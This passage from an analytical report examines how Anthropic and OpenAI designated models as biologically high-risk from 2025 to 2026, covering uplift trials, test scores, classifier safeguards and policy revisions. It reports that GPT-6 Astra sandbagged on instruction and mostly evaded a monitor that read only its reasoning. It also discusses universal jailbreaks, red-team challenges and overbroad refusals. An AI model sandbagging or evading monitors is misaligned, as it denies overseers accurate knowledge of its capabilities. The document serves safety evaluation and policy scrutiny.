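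In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, published a table of human uplift trials at seven AI developers. It listed one for Anthropic, the planning trial with Claude Opus 4, and none for OpenAI or Meta. Meta had tested Llama 3 in 2024, so the institute appears to have counted only trials of recent models. The entry for OpenAI is correct if the institute meant only trials of models without their safeguards, like Anthropic's, but wrong if it meant any controlled comparison between people with and without a model, such as this one.

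### GPT-5 and the comparison with o3

Three weeks after ChatGPT agent, OpenAI released GPT-5 and treated its reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, as High too. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats that the company had no "definitive evidence" of meaningful help to novices. Elsewhere the card describes the model as only "near the High threshold".

SecureBio found the model broadly similar to o3. The table gives the results for the standard versions of both, averaged over ten runs.

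| SecureBio test | Human experts | o3 | gpt-5-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 22.6% | 42.0% | 41.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 30.8% | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 32.4% | 49.2% | 48.0% |
| World-Class Biology | not given | 44.1% | 47.6% |

Results were similar on TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI's own new test, which has 156 questions about 52 protocols that scientists had used in their own laboratories. gpt-5-thinking scored one percentage point higher than o3.

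OpenAI applied the High label to ChatGPT agent even though it was about as capable in biology as o3, which OpenAI had placed below High in June. The label therefore makes more sense as a precaution than as a finding that the model had measurably crossed the threshold. OpenAI had decided that ChatGPT agent was too close to the threshold, and the same reasoning would seem to apply to o3. But OpenAI had already given o3 early versions of its new safeguards, so the difference in practice was smaller than the labels suggest.

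### The wording since 2025

OpenAI has continued to treat its leading models as High in biology, but it has described the decision in different ways.

| Date | Model | OpenAI's wording |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | No "definitive evidence"; "a precautionary approach" |
| August 2025 | gpt-5-thinking | The same statement; "near the High threshold" |
| June 2026 | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | Evaluations "met our threshold for High capability" |
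| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | "precautionarily treated as High" |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | Both "meet" the High threshold |

The wording in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) refers to the model's evaluation results, although it sounds like a finding that the model enables novices to create biological threats. A model can meet every threshold OpenAI has set for its written tests without anyone having shown that it enables a novice to do this. OpenAI also noted that it had treated GPT-5.5, the general model on which GPT-Rosalind-5.5 is based, as High capability.

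OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains the reasoning more fully. OpenAI thinks that one of the main obstacles for a novice is learning laboratory skills, especially tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, so it uses four written tests of these skills. Its assessment of the results no longer includes the "definitive evidence" statement. OpenAI concluded that the model should be "precautionarily treated as High" because it had exceeded the indicative threshold on three of the four tests.

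| Test | Indicative threshold | GPT-6 Astra | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The model passed the tacit-knowledge threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, to avoid underestimating its knowledge. It answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly, and refusals or partial answers added 16 more. It was right on 86% of the other 44, so it would probably have passed if it had answered every question, assuming the ones it refused were no harder than the rest. OpenAI suspects that this test and TroubleshootingBench are saturated and may retire both, which would leave one test above its threshold and one below.

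OpenAI added that further laboratory studies "may ultimately change this conclusion". It listed earlier laboratory studies among its evidence but gave no results from them in its biological assessment. Before launching ChatGPT agent, OpenAI had said it was investing in such studies. More than a year after the launch, it still expected them to provide the best evidence, and the designation was still provisional.

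OpenAI worded its newest designation more directly. In the summary of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November and quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI "determined" that both models meet the High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities. But OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra had also said that the model "reaches" the High level, and the same card then explained that this was a precaution. The firmer wording is therefore not a reliable sign that OpenAI had found proof of High capability.

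Test scores did not suddenly rise either. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points more than GPT-6 Astra, but it did worse on molecular biology and World-Class Biology. SecureBio described the changes as mixed "rather than a distinct step change".

Mowshowitz noted that scores on OpenAI's tests for the High threshold had fallen slightly, and worried that models might be sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability. OpenAI had shown that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag when told to, with its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge falling from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately got wrong. These results make a small fall in scores less reassuring,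 though they do not show that any model has sandbagged without being told to.

OpenAI has not placed any of these models at the Critical level in biology. GPT-6 Astra fell short of the threshold on all four current tests for that level, although OpenAI found most of those thresholds difficult to set and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. OpenAI also had two experts in pandemic science use an unrestricted version of GPT-6.2 Astra to look for ideas for biological threats. They concluded that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats, according to a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz also doubted that the model deserved the Critical label, but was "not so confident" that it didn't.

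## The safeguards that came with the new designations

Before 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI justified releasing a model mainly by what it could not do. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "our models' own limitations" had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. By this reasoning, a failed filter would matter little because the model could not enable a catastrophe anyway. Once Anthropic had placed Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High, each company had to argue instead that its safeguards would hold.

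Showing that safeguards work is harder than measuring a model's ability, which a developer can do before release. Safeguards have to work for as long as the model is available, against people who learn from earlier attempts. Filters also don't stop someone who steals a copy of the model and runs it elsewhere.

The companies' uncertainty about their models left some margin for error. Suppose there was a 20% chance that a model could enable a novice, and a 10% chance that an attacker could get past the safeguards for long enough to matter. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 2%. If the model certainly had the ability, the chance would be 10% with the same safeguards. Safeguards that were adequate as a precaution in 2025 may therefore be too weak for later models. Anthropic reported in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its assessments showed Claude Fable 5 "could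 provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor.

### Why single facts matter less than sustained help

The experts Anthropic consulted thought that making a biological weapon takes a lot of knowledge and skill, and that attempts often fail. Most of the help a model could give would therefore come through repeated conversations. Anthropic expected an attacker to need answers to dozens of questions over weeks or months, and OpenAI assumed a similar timescale. Anthropic noted that its ASL-3 measures often stop people from getting single, commonly available facts, although it did not design them to do so.

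Both companies concentrated on "universal jailbreaks", ways of prompting a model that reliably get past its safeguards on most questions about a subject. Suppose a filter stops nine in ten dangerous questions, roughly at random. Someone who needs one answer has a 10% chance of getting it on the first try, but someone who needs 30 will be blocked hundreds of times, and the company may notice. A universal jailbreak removes that protection, because the method that worked on the first question will work on most of the others.

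Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) acknowledges some uncertainty about whether a novice could get a useful plan in a short time and then carry it out without the model. Anthropic thought sustained advice was far more likely to help, and provisionally left short interactions out of its main analysis. It believed its safeguards would also reduce the risk from short interactions, but was less sure of this.

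### What each company put in place

Anthropic's main new safeguard was Constitutional Classifiers, language models that read what users send and what Claude writes, and block harmful content in real time. Anthropic wrote a "constitution" that described prohibited uses, clearly permitted uses, and borderline uses that could be legitimate but were relevant to the threats Anthropic was concerned about. It generated artificial prompts and answers of all three kinds and used them to train the classifiers to tell harmful conversations from acceptable ones. The classifiers at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* describes filters that also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

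OpenAI uses two models to check all ChatGPT agent traffic, including the agent's calls to outside tools. A fast classifier picks out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the user can safely see it. The reasoning model sorts content into three main categories: weapons help with almost no legitimate use, high-risk help that could serve either medicine or an attack, and general science. OpenAI also trained the agent to refuse requests in the first category and to give no detailed, practical help with those in the second.

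| Measure | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time filter | Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Topic classifier, then a reasoning model |
| Later review | Slower, more accurate monitoring | Automated and human review |
| Persistent misusers | Loss of access | Bans; police in extreme cases |
| Bug bounty | $1,500 to $26,000 | Open to selected researchers |
| Repair of weaknesses | Often 1 to 10 days | Dedicated team; no published time |
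| Vetted users | Exemptions from some filters | Trusted access, in preparation |
| Outside testing | Bounty participants and other partners | 16 specialists, FAR.AI, US and UK government institutes |
| Weight security | More than 100 new controls | A short general description |

Anthropic's slower monitoring can use more computing power because no user is waiting for it. It can't stop a harmful answer in time, but it shows how often the filters fail and provides examples for improving them. The bounty serves a similar purpose by paying people to report universal jailbreaks. Anthropic calculated that its top reward would pay a skilled tester $520 an hour if finding a universal jailbreak took 50 hours.

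When someone reports a new attack, Anthropic can have a language model write many variations on it and then train a new classifier to block them. In a test on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. Anthropic could train the new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes, although deploying it might take days. But the new classifier also wrongly blocked 21.5% of questions on a graduate-level biology test, up from 17.9%, so a quick fix can make the filter worse for students and scientists.

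### How much the filters catch

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic tested its classifiers, which blocked 100% of the prompts or answers from an internal uplift trial about planning an attack, 72.3% of those from the Virology Capabilities Test and 64.6% of those from WMDP. Anthropic did not aim for 100% on the last two because their designers had left out the most hazardous material.

The classifiers blocked nearly three-quarters of the virology test, whose questions also arise in legitimate research. Kaplan had told Perrigo that the safeguards were narrowly aimed, which may have been true relative to everything people ask Claude but was not true for virologists.

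Anthropic also applied known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions, producing about 10,000 test cases, and blocked 99.7% of them. The new classifiers blocked 98.3% of a set of attacks that had worked on an early version. A previous system that had withstood thousands of hours of testing blocked 93.1%, so the new classifiers missed about a quarter as many. These figures are less informative about new kinds of attack.

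In a public challenge, participants tried to get a model guarded by an earlier version of Anthropic's classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who succeeded on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, which took them about 50 hours on average. Anthropic cautioned that the classifiers it later deployed were smaller and might be less robust.

The answers participants obtained scored about 70% as high for detail as answers from an unrestricted model. Anthropic took this as a sign that jailbreaks often make a model less useful, which would further limit an attacker. However, participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the gap partly reflects when they stopped trying.

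OpenAI published separate figures for each layer of its system. On difficult prompts from specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the agent's own training was enough to produce a safe response 87.9% of the time, compared with 77.9% for o4-mini, which OpenAI did not treat as High. The topic classifier caught 96% of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately hard test. If the three layers failed independently, the share of difficult prompts that got past all of them would be

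12.1% × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 2.4%.

The true figure could be higher, because a prompt that misleads the agent may also mislead the model checking it. It could also be lower, because the hard test included examples that an earlier version of the monitor had missed. The two companies' percentages can't be used to compare the strength of their systems, because each company wrote its own tests.

OpenAI's system also relies on catching people who keep trying to break it. During two days of testing, OpenAI sent the testers' conversations through its normal enforcement process, and staff identified and banned every active tester. This result is encouraging, but people who spend all day trying to break a system are probably easier to notice than one patient attacker among millions of users.

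Testers found weaknesses in both companies' systems, and each company reported that it had a remedy for those it considered serious.

### Mistaken refusals and computing cost

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares the first classifiers with the version it introduced in January 2026. The first generation reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless questions by 0.38 percentage points.

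The newer system saves compute by examining most conversations only briefly. A simple probe reads numbers Claude has already computed while processing the text, and passes anything suspicious to a check that uses more compute and looks at both sides of the conversation. The system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper describing the system, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, no attack got answers to all eight target questions in detail comparable to an unprotected model's.

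A refusal rate of 0.05% means that one harmless question in 2,000 is refused, which most users would never notice. But the refusals mainly affect people who ask about biology. If 1% of harmless questions were about biology and all the mistaken refusals were among them, one harmless biology question in 20, or 5%, would be refused. The rate could be much higher for specialists who work with dangerous pathogens.

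This may explain why some scientists have found the filters frustrating. A researcher's blog post, *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), describes Claude refusing basic questions about the structure of DNA but discussing the genetics of dangerous viruses in the same week. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 refused to research a technique for preparing clinical samples, although the older Opus 5 answered the same request. This was a single request, so it can't show how common such refusals are. But a filter that blocks textbook biology and allows more sensitive topics hinders scientists without much benefit.

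When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it accepted many more mistaken refusals and intentionally blocked almost all questions about biology. The system passed these questions to a less capable Claude model instead of refusing them outright. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. Users also had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days, which presumably makes it easier to detect misuse that develops over several conversations.

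Anthropic said in August that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It had since rewritten the classifier's constitution and retrained the classifier, so that about 85% fewer biology questions were passed to another model. The change helped most with everyday medical and educational questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, and Anthropic admitted that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic also treats Opus 5 as able to help novices significantly, so passing it a dangerous question is safe only if Opus 5's own filters work.

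OpenAI published no comparable rate of mistaken refusals for ChatGPT agent. It acknowledged setting its filters to catch as much dangerous content as possible, even if they sometimes blocked safe uses. On the hard test, about 35% of what the reasoning model flagged was acceptable. The test contained an unusual number of borderline cases, so that figure does not measure how often ordinary users were blocked.

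### Exceptions for scientists

A broad filter is easier to justify if legitimate researchers can get exemptions. In May 2025, Anthropic offered exemptions from some classifier actions to organisations it already worked with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. It continued to monitor them and could turn the filters back on. By August 2026 it also had a Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to several Claude models with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic now releases its strongest model in two forms and describes one, Claude Fable 5.1, as the version for general use, with additional restrictions on high-risk biology.

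OpenAI was still building its trusted access programme when it released ChatGPT agent. Approved users would get detailed answers to questions with both peaceful and harmful uses, but the filters would still block help with weapons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced a specialised biology model, which the company made available to eligible organisations worldwide in September 2026. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier for its general models. Organisations applying for that tier must explain who they are and what they plan to do.

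Such programmes depend on the companies' ability to judge users as well as their questions. An attacker might deceive the reviewers or steal an approved user's credentials, so Anthropic pays outside firms to look for leaked credentials. Trained scientists may also have bad intentions. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development".

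Anthropic described five such cases in September 2026. They show that its monitoring can detect worrying use by specialists, but not how much it misses, and they don't establish that anyone was building a weapon. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, pointed out that the company had blocked these users voluntarily, with no law requiring it to.

### Keeping the weights secure

Someone with a stolen copy of a model's weights could question it for months without filters, monitoring or the risk of a ban. The argument that safeguards make a model safe therefore depends on preventing theft. Anthropic's most unusual measure was to limit how quickly data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give security staff time to notice. Anthropic described its first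 limits as preliminary, and expected to lower them over time until it became very difficult to steal the weights before being detected.

Any Anthropic employee who needs access to the weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the access expires automatically. Anthropic also restricted the software that can run on company devices and required more reviews of some code changes. It reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related roles, just inside the 5–10% range that it had expected ASL-3 to require.

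ASL-3 security is designed to protect against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most other attackers, but not against employees who have access to the weights or can request it, or against states that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic left out the most capable outside attackers because it reasoned that the model should not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. Such an attacker could still release the stolen model to people it would help, but Anthropic judged this unlikely, partly because it expected to notice a widely available copy and act to shut it down.

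OpenAI's public account of weight security is much shorter. It lists access controls, limits on outgoing data, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, and teams that look for threats from insiders and outsiders. It does not specify which attackers these measures should stop or whether they meet the security standard in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI may have strong protections that it prefers not to describe, but outsiders have little basis for judging them.

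### Whether the safeguards are good enough

AI Lab Watch, a blog that examines developers' safety commitments, had raised a similar problem with the framework itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version clearly better, but objected that its sections on safeguards "generally don't say anything about level of assurance". OpenAI had promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm without specifying how confident it had to be that the safeguards would work, so it could meet its commitment with fairly weak evidence.

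When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, it addressed the underlying question but did not respond to the blog. It accepted that someone might discover a new universal jailbreak after release, but considered the remaining risk small enough because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, people looking for them might be banned, and the company expected to discover and fix any that became public. Its Safety Advisory Group had also seen an internal report with details that OpenAI thought might help attackers. That is a reasonable ground for keeping those details secret, but it means the public has to trust the group's judgment on the most important evidence.

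Anthropic expected that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available at most one day in every five to ten. Over a 90-day project, that could give an attacker 9 to 18 days of access. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much a novice can learn in a short time, which Anthropic had admitted it did not know with confidence. It also expected most jailbreaks to make the model less useful, and planned to consider more demanding measures if jailbreaks became more common than it had predicted.

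Anthropic acknowledged that someone could read its policy more strictly, as requiring protection against every route to harm or safeguards that never fail. It rejected that reading because the policy calls for proportionate measures and includes plans for repairing safeguards, which would be unnecessary if safeguards had to be perfect. It interpreted the standard as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes. This is a sensible engineering goal, but the safeguards' effectiveness then depends heavily on whether Anthropic has identified those routes correctly.

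Some biosecurity specialists reacted more favourably. Teran, writing for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI in *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* for acting without definitive evidence and for opening its system to outside testers. Teran still asked how robust the filters were and how quickly OpenAI could detect and stop someone exploiting the system. OpenAI's card describes the team responsible for repairs but gives no target for how fast it must act.

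## Did the models change, or the rule for judging them?

Anthropic made its decision on 22 May 2025 and OpenAI on 17 July. Their models had improved a lot since early 2024, but the companies had also rewritten their policies and built stronger safeguards, and both had reasons to care what rivals, governments and the press thought. Any of these could have led a company to treat a model as potentially dangerous when it would once have called a similar model safe. The policy texts and test results can distinguish between some of these explanations.

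### What the policies required in 2023

Anthropic (2023) set its ASL-3 threshold in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in September 2023. A model would reach the threshold if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with search engines and textbooks. The definition did not mention novices. A model could qualify by spreading an existing ability to more people, making attacks cheaper or enabling new ones.

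Anthropic planned to use "warning sign" tests set to trigger before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer and promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute. If a model triggered a test, Anthropic had to activate the stronger protections or, if they were not ready, pause training and investigate. It could resume without those protections only if it concluded that the test had been too cautious, and it then had to write new tests. Anthropic was already committed to acting before it had proof of danger, but until a test triggered, it did not have to argue that a model was safe.

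OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. A model was rated Low if it was about as useful as textbooks or a search engine, and Medium if it gave experts meaningful help. It was rated High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create any CBRN threat. OpenAI could not deploy a High model until safeguards had brought its rating down to Medium. The same rule applied to models that OpenAI forecast would reach High. In the framework's worked example, staff present evidence that a model has become High, and the Safety Advisory Group accepts it. The framework set no default for inconclusive evidence.

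### The revisions of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, Anthropic adopted the novice threshold, the 2023 baseline and the default for inconclusive evidence, all of which it later applied to Opus 4. It now had to make an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below the threshold, instead of waiting for the model to trigger a test. It explained that tests fixed in advance might miss emerging risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

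The new policy was looser in other respects. Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. It also lengthened the interval between reassessments of post-training improvements from three months to six. A model with inconclusive results now got ASL-3 by default, but no single score required Anthropic to stop training.

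Anthropic's two revisions in 2025 did not change the novice threshold or the default. In March, it added the threshold for help to state programmes and dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before developing models that needed the level below. On 14 May, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, it reduced the range of insiders that ASL-3 security had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called this a minor revision. Neither revision made a model more likely to need ASL-3, but both reduced what Anthropic had to do before releasing one under that standard.

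OpenAI narrowed its High threshold in April 2025. The threshold no longer covered help to experts with new threats, only help to novices with known ones, and OpenAI fixed the baseline at the tools available in 2021. It moved nuclear and radiological weapons into a separate research category. It also removed the Low and Medium levels, which it said were "not operationally involved" in its work. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the removal of these levels as streamlining.

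OpenAI became more cautious about evidence. It would treat any one round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model might do in real use. It would begin work on safeguards when a model seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also began to assess each safeguard separately instead of rerunning capability tests on the protected model, a method it called a "flawed approach".

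| Date | Policy | Biological threshold | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | Substantial increase in risk, whoever the user | Warning-sign tests, with a buffer |
| December 2023 | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | High: people with basic training, or experts making new threats | Test results and forecasts; no default if inconclusive |
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds; 2023 baseline | Affirmative case for staying at ASL-2; ASL-3 by default |
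| March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | Adds a higher threshold for state programmes | Unchanged for novices |
| April 2025 | Preparedness Framework 2 | High: novices and known threats only; 2021 baseline | Preset scores plus judgment; scores taken as a lower bound |
| May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Unchanged | Unchanged |

OpenAI had just narrowed its definition of danger, so a broader definition cannot explain its decision on ChatGPT agent. The new rule of evidence doesn't explain much either. Under the December 2023 framework, a forecast that a model would reach High was already enough to require safeguards before release, and OpenAI made that forecast about its next models in June 2025.

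For Anthropic, the October 2024 change mattered more because it determined what would happen if the evidence on a model like Opus 4 was unclear. Anthropic changed the policy again in February 2026, adopting version 3.0, which relies on regular risk reports and external review. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes another addition to the policy, a public list of safety goals. Anthropic said that missing these goals would "reflect poorly" on the company.

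### Different decisions under the same policy

The new burden of proof does not fully explain why Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4. In February 2025, Anthropic judged Claude 3.7 Sonnet under the same novice threshold and the same default, yet kept it at ASL-2. It also kept Claude Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 on the day it released Opus 4. Both models had helped people much less than Opus 4 did in the planning trials. Differences between the models seem to explain these decisions, although the default determined what Anthropic did once it was unsure.

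The same comparison leads to a different conclusion for OpenAI. OpenAI judged both o3 and ChatGPT agent under the April framework and gave them different labels, although SecureBio found them about equally capable in biology. Improved capability therefore explains little of the change in OpenAI's judgment between April and July. It explains more of the change over the longer period. Most of the improvement came before the label changed, since deep research had already far outscored GPT-4o on OpenAI's unpublished virology questions.

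The tests also changed. OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low in August 2024, months before the Virology Capabilities Test showed that the model roughly matched the median expert. Some 2024 models might have looked more worrying at the time if SecureBio had finished that test a year earlier.

### Opus 4 by the standard of 2024

In early 2024, researchers mostly tested whether people with a model outperformed people without one by more than chance would explain. Opus 4 passes that test. The group with the model averaged 63% ± 13% and the control group 25% ± 13%, a gain of 38 percentage points. The strength of this evidence depends on what Anthropic meant by "± 13%".

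If it is the standard error of each average, meaning the typical error from having sampled only a few people, the standard error of the gap is

√(13² + 13²) ≈ 18.4 points,

and the gain is about 2.1 standard errors. If it is a 95% interval, the gain is about 4.1 standard errors. If it is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the gain is about 6.2. A one-sided test at the usual 5% level needs about 1.7.

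The gain is least certain if the 13 points are a standard error, but that is also the least plausible reading. With nine people in the control group, their scores would need a standard deviation of 39 points. Since their average was 25%, nearly all of them would have had to score close to either 0% or 100%. On the other two readings, the gain would still be statistically significant after a correction strict enough for 25 comparisons.

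But the 2024 standard would also have counted against models that Anthropic left at ASL-2. If "±" marks a 95% interval, the gain for outside participants was about 2.2 standard errors with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 2.0 with Sonnet 4, so both gains were significant. Anthropic accepted them because its 2025 rule allowed a real effect as long as participants scored no more than 2.8 times as high as the control group. In this respect the rule was more permissive than a significance test.

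Some researchers would give statistical significance less weight. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot study with OpenAI's o1 that was too small to produce significant results, and recommends that future studies focus on how a model helps people.

### GPT-4 by the standard of 2025

Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of ten than experts without it, and the rule of 2025 asks how large the true gain could have been. OpenAI had 25 experts in each group. If their scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval would be

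0.88 + 1.645 × 2 × √(2/25) ≈ 1.8 points.

If averaging over the five tasks had reduced the standard deviation to 0.9 points, the upper end would be about 1.3.

Whether that rules out serious uplift depends on what counts as serious. A gain of 1.8 points would reach Anthropic's limit of 2.8 times the control score only if experts with the internet alone had averaged 1 out of 10. They presumably did better, so GPT-4 would pass by that limit. But the study could not exclude a gain of 1 point, which someone else might consider dangerous, and OpenAI had not set a limit of its own. Marcus, criticizing the study, pointed out that researchers can reject the hypothesis of no effect but can never prove it. A developer can only rule out effects above some size, so it has to choose that size first.

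The trial would also have fallen short of Anthropic's later standard because no novice had used the unrestricted GPT-4. OpenAI would have had to rely on the model's visible weaknesses, such as the vague answers and errors that testers found in 2023, rather than on the lack of a significant difference in the trial. That evidence would probably have been enough for GPT-4.

OpenAI's own framework was ambiguous about such a result. To illustrate a Low rating, the beta version included a sample scorecard with an invented entry in which undergraduates and biologists with doctorates "experience no improvement in success rates" when they add GPT to a search engine. Six weeks later, OpenAI published a trial with almost the same design. A gain of 0.88 points is not literally "no improvement", even if it isn't statistically significant. But a significant gain for experts would have suggested at most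 a Medium rating, and OpenAI could release Medium models. The dispute over the statistical correction therefore affected how worried people should be about GPT-4, but probably not whether OpenAI could keep selling it.

### When precaution is justified

Someone who accepts that the evidence is unclear still has to decide what to do. A simple version of the precautionary argument compares the expected harm that safeguards would prevent with what they cost. A developer should apply them if

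p × r × L > C,

where p is the probability that the model gives serious uplift, r is the share of the resulting risk that the safeguards remove, L is the loss to expect if the model does give serious uplift, and C is the cost of the safeguards, including mistaken refusals. L is not the death toll of the worst possible attack. It is an average that allows for the chance that nobody tries, or that everyone who tries fails.

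Suppose the safeguards cost 1 unit (C), the harm would be a loss of 1,000 units (L), and the safeguards would remove half the risk (r). They are then justified if the probability that the model is dangerous (p) is above 0.2%, so a developer that was 99% sure its model was harmless should still apply them. This threshold depends heavily on the inputs, which nobody knows well. If L were 50, the threshold would be 4%, and if the safeguards also removed only a tenth of the risk, it would be 20%.

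This argument already existed in 2024. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* quoted Gizmodo, which had jokingly asked what a few percentage points matter when the outcome is the end of humanity. OpenAI made the same point more soberly when it said that false negatives could be much more harmful than false positives.

The obvious objection is that this argument applies to too many systems. In early 2024, few people could have been 99.8% sure that GPT-4 gave nobody serious help, and the same could be true of a much weaker model or even a good search engine. If the threshold for restricting a model is low enough, a developer will restrict everything it makes and have no reason to test anything.

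Rule-out tests provide a reply, because a good one can push p below even a very low line. Suppose a developer starts with a 5% suspicion that its model is dangerous. It runs an easy test on which 98% of dangerous models, but only 10% of harmless ones, would score above the cutoff. If the model scores below the cutoff, the probability that it is dangerous falls to

(0.05 × 0.02) / (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 0.12%,

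which is under the 0.2% line, so the developer can release the model with ordinary safeguards. If the model scores above the cutoff, the probability rises to about 34%. The formula then recommends heightened safeguards, although the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous. This is close to Anthropic's position on Opus 4, with the difference that Anthropic published no probability.

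The reply works only if harmless models usually fail the test. Suppose models improve so much that 90% of the harmless ones also score above the cutoff. A high score then raises p only from 5% to about 5.4%, but p is still far above the line, so the developer has to act. Once every new model passes every easy test, developers have to take precautions with all of them until someone produces a harder test. This is roughly what happened to Anthropic's small models between Claude Haiku 4.5 and Haiku 5.5.

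### Safeguards that had become ready

Under this formula, a company could also change its decision without changing its opinion of the danger. Before a developer has effective filters, its main way to remove the risk is to withhold the model. Withholding removes nearly all the risk, so r is about 1, but it costs far more. If C is 100 and L is still 1,000, withholding is justified only if p is above 10%. A developer that put p at 3% would therefore be justified in releasing the model without filters in 2024 and with them in 2025.

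Anthropic and OpenAI both described their decisions as partly precautionary. Anthropic wrote that launching Opus 4 under ASL-3 let it develop and refine the protections "before we needed them". OpenAI used its experience with the early safeguards on o3 to improve its filters and "work out the kinks" in human review. OpenAI also considered it unacceptable to "wait and see" whether an attack occurred before deciding how much protection was enough.

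Anthropic's explanation does not make it entirely clear whether its policy required it to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution", which suggests that it had a choice. But the policy also made ASL-3 the default for a model that Anthropic could not clear, and it had not cleared Opus 4. Both could be true if Anthropic first chose ASL-3 voluntarily and then found that it had no good case for ASL-2.

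Each company also had an incentive to find its models safe until its safeguards were ready. If OpenAI had found a model dangerous before then, it could not have released it. Anthropic would have needed interim measures, such as blocking answers or sending some questions to a weaker model, and would have had to withdraw the model if those failed. An outsider can't tell whether Anthropic's staff, who argued at length over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, would still have kept it at ASL-2 if the ASL-3 filters had already been running.

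The evidence from May counts against the readiness of safeguards as the main cause. Anthropic could have put the finished safeguards on Sonnet 4 too, but it used them only on the model that had done much better in the planning trial. Having a filter also gives a company no reason to believe that its model is more dangerous. Readiness explains why the companies were able to act on their doubts, but they had those doubts because their models had passed the easier tests.

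### Pressure from governments, the press and rivals

Gizmodo suspected in 2024 that OpenAI's reassuring message was meant to ease policymakers' worries. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had raised the concern that AI could "substantially lower the barrier for entry" to biological weapons. Semafor likewise suggested that OpenAI could be playing down the danger.

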